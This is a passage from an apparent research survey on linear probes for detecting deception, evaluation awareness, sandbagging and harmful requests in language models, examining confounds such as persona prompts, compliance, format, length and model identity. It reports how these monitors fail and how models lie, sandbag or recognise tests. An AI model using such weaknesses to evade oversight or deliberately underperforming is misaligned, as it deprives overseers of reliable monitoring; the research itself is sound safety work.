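In the first version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it. The system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly, so a probe could score 1.0 by detecting the persona. The second version, called shared-persona prefill, places both answers after the persona prompt. To score well, a probe has to rank, for example, a conspiracy theorist's claim that the Moon landing was staged below the assistant's statement that it was real.

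The eight earlier probes included the two main deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (called RepE and role-play in the table below) and the two single-question probes. The other four were:

- a truth probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and Spanish words, with their negations, which von Klinski and colleagues tested both as plain text and in a chat format;
- the honesty direction of Zou and colleagues, from pairs of honest and untruthful instructions placed before the same true statements;
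- the probe from *Did you lie?*, which uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that follow-up question;
- a probe trained on DolusChat, a collection of 129,776 responses that pairs truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt.

### Three reversed correlations

Under the shared persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the instruction to play the character. Von Klinski and colleagues built three smaller datasets to find out which of these properties misleads a probe, each designed so that truth conflicts with one property.

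For likelihood, they used a quiz in which false answers earn points. After 16 rounds, nearly all with false answers, the model gave the false answer the higher probability in all 100 pairs. But the prompt also states the correct assessment for each question, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the reply agrees with that text.

In the persona belief set, the prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and allows the reply to agree or disagree with this. The false answer therefore matches Nora's belief without following an instruction. This set also has 100 pairs.

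In the compliance test, the model has to give the answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. There are 200 true and 200 false answers. The table shows all the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
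| Factual statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| RepE, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou honesty direction | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| *Did you lie?* | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| One pair, MacDiarmid | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
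| Self-description, Goldowsky-Dill | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When each answer followed its own prompt, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. Under the shared persona prompt, Goldowsky-Dill RepE fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and *Did you lie?* from 0.901 to 0.328. The unfamiliar combination of prompt and answer isn't enough to explain the drop, because the two probes scored 0.819 and 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. One answer in each pair still didn't match the prompt, but the true answer was now the likelier and more compliant one.

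On the compliance test, every earlier probe except self-description scores below chance. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in that dataset, so the identity from the previous section applies. The DolusChat probe has an AUROC of 0.032 for truth and therefore 0.968 for whether the answer is in the right brackets. The self-description probe appears to be an exception only because its sign was chosen empirically. With the opposite sign, it would score 0.804 in the first column and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others.

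Likelihood and compliance mislead different probes. The chat-format truth probe and *Did you lie?* both score 1.000 when the true answer is improbable, but 0.105 and 0.141 when it breaks a formatting rule. The truth probe's training data included negated statements, which may explain why it handles improbable true answers well. The data included no true answers that violated an instruction.

The Gemma results show that the training data alone don't determine the confound. The DolusChat probe scored 0.989 on compliance in Gemma 3 but 0.355 in Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, *Did you lie?* scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests, but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, down from 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that they have probably not found all the confounds. One candidate is the follow-up question itself, because the probe reads the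 activation at the model's reply to it, and a model still in character may treat the true answer as the lie.

### Forced-opposite questions

Their remedy is to add the missing combinations to the training data. In one forced-opposite question, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both possible replies, labelling "Yes" as honest and "No" as a lie. The false reply follows the instruction, and they confirmed that the model assigns it more than 99% of the probability shared by the two replies. These examples make up a third of the new probe's training data, while plain and negated statements of fact make up the rest.

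Under the additive model, the fitting method still matters with such data. Suppose a false reply to "Please state a fact" counts as non-compliant. Then two thirds of the true replies in the training data are compliant, as are one third of the false ones. The difference of means would be t plus one third of the compliance vector, so the confound would shrink but not disappear. The new probe uses logistic regression, which can discount compliance further because compliance now varies within both classes.

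The new probe scored 0.976 under the shared persona prompt in Llama and never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models. The DolusChat probe did better under the shared persona prompt in Gemma 3, scoring 0.934 compared with 0.900 for the new probe.

The researchers designed the probe's training data to counter the confounds on which they then tested it, so they acknowledge that its perfect scores on the three confound tests in Llama are unsurprising. But they report that the same data also improved performance on the personas, which appear nowhere in the training set. They take this as evidence that the confounds at least partly explain why the earlier probes failed.

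The reply is fair but inconclusive, because the shared persona prompt also puts truth in conflict with likelihood and compliance. Success on that prompt shows that the correction carries over from one-word answers about chemical symbols to full sentences about history and astronomy, but not that the probe would still work with a confound nobody has thought of.

The researchers found where the improvement came from with an ablation, changing the old truth probe into the new one step by step. The table gives the results for Llama.

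| Version | Shared persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Factual statements, plain text | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Using the end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Adding the chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Adding forced-opposite questions | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on the personas came from using the activation at the end-of-reply token. The forced-opposite questions accounted for nearly all of the gain on compliance and a further 0.09 on the personas. A low score on the persona test can therefore result from the choice of token as well as from a confound.

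Fictional characters were the hardest for the new probe. Under the shared persona prompt, its score for the British wizard from the Harry Potter books was 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that facts about these invented worlds are entangled with real ones inside the model because the training text describes the worlds at length.

### False statements that deceive nobody

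Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied the same weakness by collecting responses that resemble lies but, in their view, are honest. They counted how often the two main probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues flagged these responses. Every response is labelled "honest", so every flag is a false positive. The model was again Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Some responses are openly false, as when the model completes a sentence sarcastically, or plays "wrong answers only" and describes the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines. In others, the model speaks as a character with limited knowledge, such as a medieval peasant or an alien who has just arrived on Earth. The rest reuse deceptive replies from the original role-play data in a harmless setting. For example, the model recites a student's false excuse as an actor in rehearsal, paraphrases a deceptive line for a writer,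 or translates one into Spanish.

Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the responses on the sarcasm, "wrong answers only" and recital tests, but less than 36% on the alien, paraphrase and translation tests. On the medieval peasant test, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% and the one trained on instructions flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play framing, false content or text about deception, and cannot distinguish lying from acting.

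The low rates for paraphrase and translation count against the simplest version of this conclusion, since those responses also repeat deceptive content. The scoring may partly explain the low rates, because it averages over every token of the response. In the published examples, the assistant adds explanatory remarks to its paraphrases and translations, which would lower the average, whereas recited lines appear on their own. Gupta and colleagues limit their claim to these two probes under these conditions.

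### Is a role-played falsehood a lie?

The two studies would label some of the same behaviour in opposite ways. Gupta and colleagues count a falsehood told as part of an agreed role as honest, because nobody intends to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false claim about the Moon landing as a lie even if the user asked it to play a conspiracy theorist. They justify this on safety grounds, because the user sees the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. A probe that flags every role-played falsehood would be nearly perfect under the second definition and useless under the first, so an AUROC for "lying" means little without the labelling rule.

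Marks and Tegmark avoided the problem by restricting truth to the factual accuracy of statements. They explicitly distinguished this from deception and compliance. Their example of compliance is a model that says Paris is in Egypt when told to answer incorrectly.

If lying means contradicting one's own beliefs, the dispute depends partly on whether a model playing a character believes what it says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this with 15 historical personas, including Darwin and generic figures from past eras. They compared false claims each persona would have accepted, such as that an aether carries light, with false claims on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

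They scored the claims with truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on a persona raised the score of claims the persona would have accepted by only 0.05. A behavioural test without probes gave a similar result. When challenged with "Are you sure?", the fine-tuned models defended the persona's false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 65% for statements that were true both then and now.

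These results favour treating such role-play as acting, in which case the model keeps its default belief and a detector could in principle recover it. But the probe evidence is partly circular. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, which is the possibility the stress tests were meant to examine. They also put the claims in the user's message, so the model was not asserting them. Their plain-text probe worked in the chat format only at deep layers of Llama. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but was at chance at layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues used layer 18 for their plain-text version, which may help explain its weak results on the personas.

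More intensive training, designed to instil a character's voice and worldview, produced a different result. Llama defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time after this training, and the probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. If training replaces the assistant's beliefs, measuring honesty against the original assistant's beliefs would classify some sincere statements as lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid personas by measuring the model's belief separately for each question. They keep a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer in all ten neutral runs, then add a hint that pushes the model towards another answer. A reply that follows the hint counts as deceptive. A detector can't identify the deceptive replies from the transcript alone.

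This method assumes that the hint changes what the model says but not what it believes. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives a reason to check this assumption. It fitted a truthfulness probe to the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, froze it, and followed its score after the user spoke again. The score moved with the answer the model kept. The model's belief may have changed, or the probe may have been tracking the model's current answer all along.

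## Format, length and source in probes for evaluation awareness and harmful behaviour

Researchers can build true and false statements from the same template, but they usually take test prompts from one dataset and ordinary prompts from another, and likewise for harmful and harmless requests. The datasets also differ in layout, length and subject matter, so the difference between the class means includes these differences too.

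### Test questions and chat messages

Benchmark questions tend to follow a fixed layout, often with four lettered options, while people write to a chatbot in whatever form they like. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) uses a two-by-two design to separate context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) from format (benchmark or casual).

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
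|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | ShareGPT messages |

MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests school science and GSM8K tests school mathematics. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and MuTual is a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues. To fill the top-right cell, the language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they needed and rewrote those that suited a benchmark template. It was told to preserve the task and not to mention an evaluation.

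The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages 113, so Devbunova divided the range of question lengths into 30 bins and drew as many ShareGPT messages from each bin as there were questions in it. This histogram matching produced 1,076 prompts per class with similar lengths. It covered only these two cells, so the rewritten messages remained slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

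Devbunova then trained logistic probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, the usual contrast in this research. The other learned from all four cells, with a fifth of the data held out for testing. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
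|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's decisions followed the format almost exactly. Results at earlier and later layers were nearly the same. Tone made no difference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic style without a benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. At first, some of the benchmark-style rewrites included an answer, and the probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice ones. Removing the answers raised the rate to about 94%, presumably because real benchmark prompts don't contain them.

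A four-option question is also a reasonable sign of a test, so a model that recognises tests might well take the rewritten messages for tests. Devbunova claims only that a probe trained on the usual contrast can't separate evaluation awareness from the prompt's layout, not that Llama lacks evaluation awareness.

### Format cancels, but source remains

According to Devbunova, the probe trained on all four cells did learn the underlying concept. The additive model helps to check this. Let t be the vector for evaluation context and f the vector for benchmark format. Let s_B, s_M and s_S stand for everything else that is typical of benchmark questions, MuTual lines and ShareGPT messages. The standard training data then give

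δ = t + f + s_B − s_S.

With four cells of equal size, format is equally common in both classes and cancels:

δ = t + ½(s_B + s_M) − s_S.

The source terms remain because both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does. The labels "evaluation" and "not from ShareGPT" coincide on every training example (perfect aliasing), so logistic regression can't separate them either. The held-out prompts come from the same sources, so testing on them can't reveal the problem.

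The MuTual cell makes this explanation more plausible. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and describes the cell as an approximation. Without the rest of the dialogue or a question about it, a first line contains little evidence that the model is being tested, yet the probe classified all of these lines as evaluation. It may have detected scripted conversation or short prompts.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment. Devbunova concludes that evaluation-awareness probes should not serve as general safety monitors. But these prompts exist to evaluate models, so the result also counts against the claim that the four-cell probe detects evaluation in general. Many of the prompts are plain instructions and may resemble ShareGPT messages, or Llama may not recognise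 them as tests. However, Devbunova notes that the earlier probes of Nguyen and colleagues consistently flagged safety benchmarks as evaluations.

A linear probe can easily identify a question's source from activations. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A logistic probe on Qwen3-14B identified the intended type of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32. Since each type came from a single benchmark, the probe could equally have been identifying the benchmark. It was still almost perfect at telling apart the two benchmarks that offer four answer options, so it didn't need the number of options to do this.

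Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the source, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. But when each type of reasoning comes from its own source, removing what the source predicts also removes any average difference between the types of reasoning. The regression makes the three class means nearly equal, and by the LEACE theorem a logistic probe can then do little better than guess, so accuracy would have dropped just as far even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly.

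The same correction would remove any evaluation signal from Devbunova's data. Separating context from source requires new data, such as evaluation and deployment prompts from a single source, or test prompts from sources absent from the probe's training data.

Using contrast pairs keeps this problem out of the training data, but the test data can reintroduce it. Heidari and colleagues computed their vector from matched pairs but tested it on WildChat conversations and questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, two sources that differ in many ways besides context. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in later ones. The model has done little processing in the earliest layers, so the high score there suggests that the probe detects a surface cue. Heidari and colleagues compared their probes with random vectors, but that control can't show which difference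 between WildChat and MASK the probes use.

They also tested 1,000 prompts from a single source, MASK, comparing the probe's score with another model's rating of whether the output showed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value for every model and layer. In four of the six models, even the best layer did no better than the random-direction baseline. However, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs got the lowest rating, which left little variation for any probe to predict.

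### Asking the models

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (June 2026) used Devbunova's dataset to test how well open models themselves tell evaluation from deployment. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on a set of chat transcripts, although Devbunova's four-cell probe had been almost perfect in the same model. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both models scored above 0.9 on real benchmark questions but near zero on the rewritten ShareGPT messages, much like the standard probe.

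Nayan and colleagues accept that the four-cell probe recovered a genuine context signal, which would mean that Llama represents the context without using it in its answers. Alternatively, the prompts may contain little information about context, and the probe may have learned to distinguish their sources. A gap between the model's answers and the probe's accuracy fits both explanations.

They also report that the internal signal persists when questions are reworded. A logistic probe trained on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which asks models about their own circumstances, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out questions, while Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy on such questions fell from 0.575 to 0.338. This rules out a probe that depends on exact wording. But rewording doesn't change a question's subject matter, so a probe that had learned a difference in content between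 the two kinds of question would also pass.

The paper's title refers to a comparison of six measures of evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant, at −0.79: models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests. Skill at recognising test transcripts had a correlation of −0.18 with performance on the four-cell dataset and −0.11 with probe AUROC. Each comparison covered only 32 to 36 models, so a correlation had to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the comparisons could have missed moderate correlations. Still, a high probe AUROC seems to be a poor guide to whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

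### Response length in a persona test

Length can predict a label even when a researcher has chosen the prompts carefully, because the researcher doesn't control how much the model writes. In *Latent Safety Probes* (November 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues at Fujitsu audited probes in five safety scenarios against an eleven-part validation contract. One scenario changes the conversational persona around a request. The probe's score is the predicted harmfulness of the request minus the predicted chance of refusal, and the label records whether a follow-up succeeded.

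In this scenario, the probes' average AUROC was 0.204 higher than that of the behavioural comparator, which scores the prompt and the response. Li and colleagues then added a baseline, a logistic regression given only the length of the response, and tested it on 800 items per model.

| Model | AUROC of probe | AUROC of response length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.728 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.583 | 0.655 |
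| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.640 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 0.548 | 0.710 |

For Llama, length almost determines the label, possibly because refusals are short and formulaic. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected replies from the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions. Half of the replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among replies to harmless instructions appeared in only about 1% of them. A probe that uses activations from the reply could detect such a stock phrase, or the brevity that comes with it, instead of anything about the model's decision.

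The baseline's 0.995 shows that a probe could do very well on this label without any information about safety, so even a high score would have been weak evidence. The baseline doesn't show that Llama's probe itself uses length, and a good length detector would have scored far above the probe's 0.728.

Only Mistral's probe beat its length baseline, by 0.025 AUROC. If the 800 items split evenly between the classes, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A probe that scores below the length baseline may still be useful among replies of the same length. Li and colleagues note that they compared raw scores, and they do not claim that Mistral's probe adds information beyond length.

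### When length was the wrong explanation

A strong correlation with length can also be misleading, as in Alam's study of attention heads that seemed to produce biased answers. The correlation was near-perfect in Qwen and −0.77 in Llama. In both models, at least eight of the ten highest-scoring heads were among the ten that responded most strongly to short answers, and four further controls also supported the length explanation.

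After Alam added the missing long unfair and short fair answers, the heads' score still correlated strongly with length (−0.76) when all four instructions were pooled. The correlations under each instruction were very different.

| Instruction | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Think step by step | 0.224 | 0.615 |
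| Explain in detail | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| Answer in one short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

If the heads responded to length, the values in the first column should all have the same sign. Alam considers the one-sentence answers decisive, but they averaged only 10 tokens and varied little in length, which by itself would weaken any correlation with length. The step-by-step answers are better evidence, because the longer ones had slightly higher scores.

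Most of the overall correlation came from differences between the instructions. The instruction alone explained 64% of the variance in the score, length alone 43%, and the fairness label alone 27%. Scores also did not consistently rise or fall with length. The one-sentence answers and the step-by-step answers (about 384 tokens) tended to have high scores, while the detailed answers (about 165 tokens) tended to have low ones.

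Alam predicted before the experiment that the heads would follow length and not the label, and reports that both predictions about the label failed. The study concerns attention heads, but a researcher could make the same mistake with a probe by pooling several prompt types when computing its correlation with length. To run a comparable experiment for the persona test, a researcher could ask the models for long refusals and short compliant answers, then check whether the probe's score follows length or refusal.

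### Which model wrote the text

In Alam's data, the instruction that produced an answer mattered more than the answer's length. The model that produced it can matter too. Lin and colleagues' detector was meant to catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, but its recall fell from 89% (95% confidence interval 82 to 94%) to 2% (0 to 8%) within a single model. The intervals are far apart, so sampling error doesn't explain the drop.

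A difference in writing style between two models helps a detector when the test data have the same mixture of models as the training data, but doesn't help it compare outputs from a single model.

Model identity is the better explanation for the fall in recall to 2%, although recall depends on the threshold and could also have fallen because all the scores shifted while deceptive texts still ranked higher. Lin and colleagues found that such probes also separated one model's honest text from another's with high accuracy. Neither class contained deception, so the probes must have used some other difference between the models.

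A method that compares a model's behaviour across contexts did detect the sandbagging itself, catching 67% of it with 5% false positives. Lin and colleagues found another confound when they had a trusted model rate answers for suspicion. The ratings correlated strongly with whether the answer was wrong (0.66 in absolute value). A sandbagging model gives wrong answers on purpose, but an honest model also makes mistakes, so Lin and colleagues recommend controlling for correctness as well as model identity.

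### Harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets

Probes for harmful requests often have this problem in both training and testing. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the usual design, with harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Its main classifier, a support vector machine on the last layer's activation at the last token, exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly exceeded 95% on the same data.

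They then trained the classifier on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested it on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified as harmful for some of the models.

| Model and harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
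| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTails | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTails | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |

In the first and third rows, the classifier flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, likely because it had learned to separate questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, and Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench also consist mostly of instructions, so such a classifier would label their prompts harmless.

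To test for such cues, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while preserving their grammar and length, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions, compared with nearly all of the originals. The harmful content made some difference, but much less than the form of the prompt did.

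GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to change their form as well, and the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. Violent words also caused false positives, at a rate of 40 to 80% on safe questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

These experiments show that probes trained on two datasets can fail badly, but they don't show that activations lack information about harm. The Fujitsu audit includes a more successful example, though it started from a flawed one. In the audit's evaluation-framing scenario, the text around each request contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. A paraphrasing check did not reveal the problem. It lowered the AUROC by only 0.007 because the paraphrases kept the numbers.

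Li and colleagues repaired the design by fixing the numbering and keeping requests that appeared in training out of the test set. They then trained new logistic probes on the last prompt token to predict whether the model's response would be unsafe. The AUROC was 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for the other three models.

For Llama, the score was still 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so a difference between a harmful and a harmless dataset can't explain it. The probe must have used something that distinguishes the requests Llama answered unsafely from those it handled safely.

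Separate probes for the harmfulness of the request also transferred to an external dataset, with AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Wang and colleagues' results may differ partly because they reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can fall sharply when all scores shift.

Li and colleagues warn that near-duplicate requests and cues to the source may remain even in the repaired study. Other language models supplied the labels for unsafe responses, so the probes may also have learned some of those models' errors.

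## Difference of means against logistic regression in experiments

Logistic regression can discount a confound that varies within the classes, whereas the difference of means always includes it. Logistic regression usually does better on held-out examples from the training dataset, but the difference of means has often done better on transfer to other datasets. The covariance matrix explains much of this pattern.

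### Early transfer tests

Marks and Tegmark trained probes in LLaMA-13B on one set of true and false statements and tested them on others. On average, the difference of means transferred slightly better than logistic regression, but the choice of method often mattered little, as in the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark also subtracted each dataset's mean from its activations, which protects any probe from an overall shift in the activations. This may not be possible for a monitor used on unfamiliar text.

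In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) found a larger gap. They fine-tuned eight base models, each in three prompt formats, to judge addition problems. The resulting "quirky" models judge the sum correctly when the prompt names Alice, but accept sums whose first digit is one too high when it names Bob. They trained probes on 4,096 easy problems with Alice and tested them on hard problems with Bob, where the model's output no longer follows the truth.

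In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.81 for the truth, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for linear discriminant analysis, which uses the covariance-corrected direction. The difference of means scored higher than both in all three prompt formats. However, Mallen and Belrose used a single penalty strength for logistic regression, and a different one might have narrowed the gap.

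*How well do truth probes generalise?* extended the comparison to 18 datasets, from statements about cities to film reviews, using Llama-2-13b-chat. It covered about 1,500 probes, from eight methods at ten layers, each trained on 400 examples. The best was a difference-of-means probe, which achieved on average 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on each test dataset.

Coming first in such a large comparison is weak evidence that a method is better, and most methods had similar averages. The exception was linear discriminant analysis, which did well on new examples from its training dataset but transferred clearly worse than the other methods. A coauthor of *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same pattern in a comment on the post.

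### Held-out examples from the same dataset

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods recognise text that expresses a given concept. The difference of means was among the best. According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, its mean AUROC was 0.942, and a fitted linear probe was also among the leaders. Fitting a vector therefore brought no clear benefit over subtracting means on this benchmark. Sparse autoencoders, which learn features without labels, reached only 0.695.

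The benefit was large in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, which compared all three directions in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contains two incompatible instructions, one from the developer and one from the user. For example, one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. The probe reads the last token of the prompt and predicts which instruction the model will follow. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, at each probe's best layer.

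| Predictor | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 |
| Covariance-corrected direction | 0.97 |
| Description of the prompt, without activations | 0.80 |

The last row is a surface baseline, a classifier that uses only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side gave it. It does almost as well as the difference of means because some types of conflict nearly always end the same way.

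The data contain 41 types of conflict, so activations within each class vary for many reasons unrelated to the outcome. A covariance correction can discount this variation. The corrected direction was almost perpendicular to δ, with an average absolute cosine of 0.022 across layers. Its average absolute cosine with the logistic direction was 0.296.

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between logistic regression and the difference of means can depend on the dataset. They reduced activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to 64 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and then trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from information-seeking ones. On Twitter questions, logistic regression had an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for the difference of means. On Reddit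 questions, logistic regression was only slightly ahead.

The two probes had similar scores but ranked the questions differently. On the Reddit data, the cosine between their vectors was about 0.5. Yao and colleagues also compared the 20% of test questions that each probe ranked as most rhetorical. The two lists typically had a Jaccard index of 0.25, meaning they shared about 40% of their entries. Two random lists of that size would share 20% on average.

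Results for image models also depend on the data. In *SwordBench* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine consistently detected concepts best, especially where concepts often occur together. Methods based on averages found more accurate directions in cleaner datasets.

### Changes of writing style

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested how well probes transfer between writing styles when the facts stay the same. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, each with one right and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, patient language, colloquial text, and clinical notes full of abbreviations and sentence fragments. The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested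 them on the other 100 in all four styles. They used four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

On textbook prose, the mean AUROC was 0.776 for logistic regression and 0.754 for the difference of means. Both were measured at the layer where logistic regression did best on the textbook test data, which slightly favours logistic regression. On the other three styles, AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 for logistic regression and 0.075 for the difference of means, so the two ended up about equal. But on clinical notes, the difference of means did better in all four models, by 0.070 on average.

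The contrast was stronger when the probes used the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the question. The table shows mean AUROCs over the four models.

| Style | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.708 |
| Patient | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Colloquial | 0.598 | 0.653 |
| Clinical note | 0.566 | 0.685 |

Logistic regression scores higher on familiar text, but its score falls more as the style moves away from the training data. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the penalty on the weights ties the logistic probe too closely to textbook prose. This seems unlikely, because a stronger penalty moves the fitted vector towards δ, which did better on clinical notes. A penalty that was too weak would explain their results at least as well, and they used only one strength.

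### Different kinds of lies

Logistic regression has the better average in Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, although every test is a transfer test. They trained deception probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B using labelled honest and deceptive responses, including 1,000 samples from DolusChat. They tested the probes on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models:

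- Convincing Game, where a prompt tells the model to persuade the user of something false about itself;
- Gender Secret, where the model denies knowing the user's gender;
- Harm-Pressure Choice, where the model deliberately picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context;
- Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, where the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

The table gives AUROCs at two depths in the model, 20% and 66% of the way through its layers.

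| Test dataset | Logistic, 20% | δ, 20% | Logistic, 66% | δ, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Logistic regression averages 0.47 and the difference of means 0.41. Convincing Game accounts for the whole gap. On the other three datasets, both methods average about 0.37, which is worse than chance. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest gap is again on Convincing Game, where logistic regression scores 0.67 and the difference of means 0.53.

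Neither method scores close to what a probe can achieve with the model's activations. Moustafa and colleagues trained a logistic probe on half of each test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.93 on the other half. They interpret the scores near 0.14 as a sign that the model represents denials of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to direct fabrications. Other explanations are possible. For example, such denials resemble refusals, so a probe that had learned something related to refusal could also rank them in reverse.

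### Examples that only logistic regression could use

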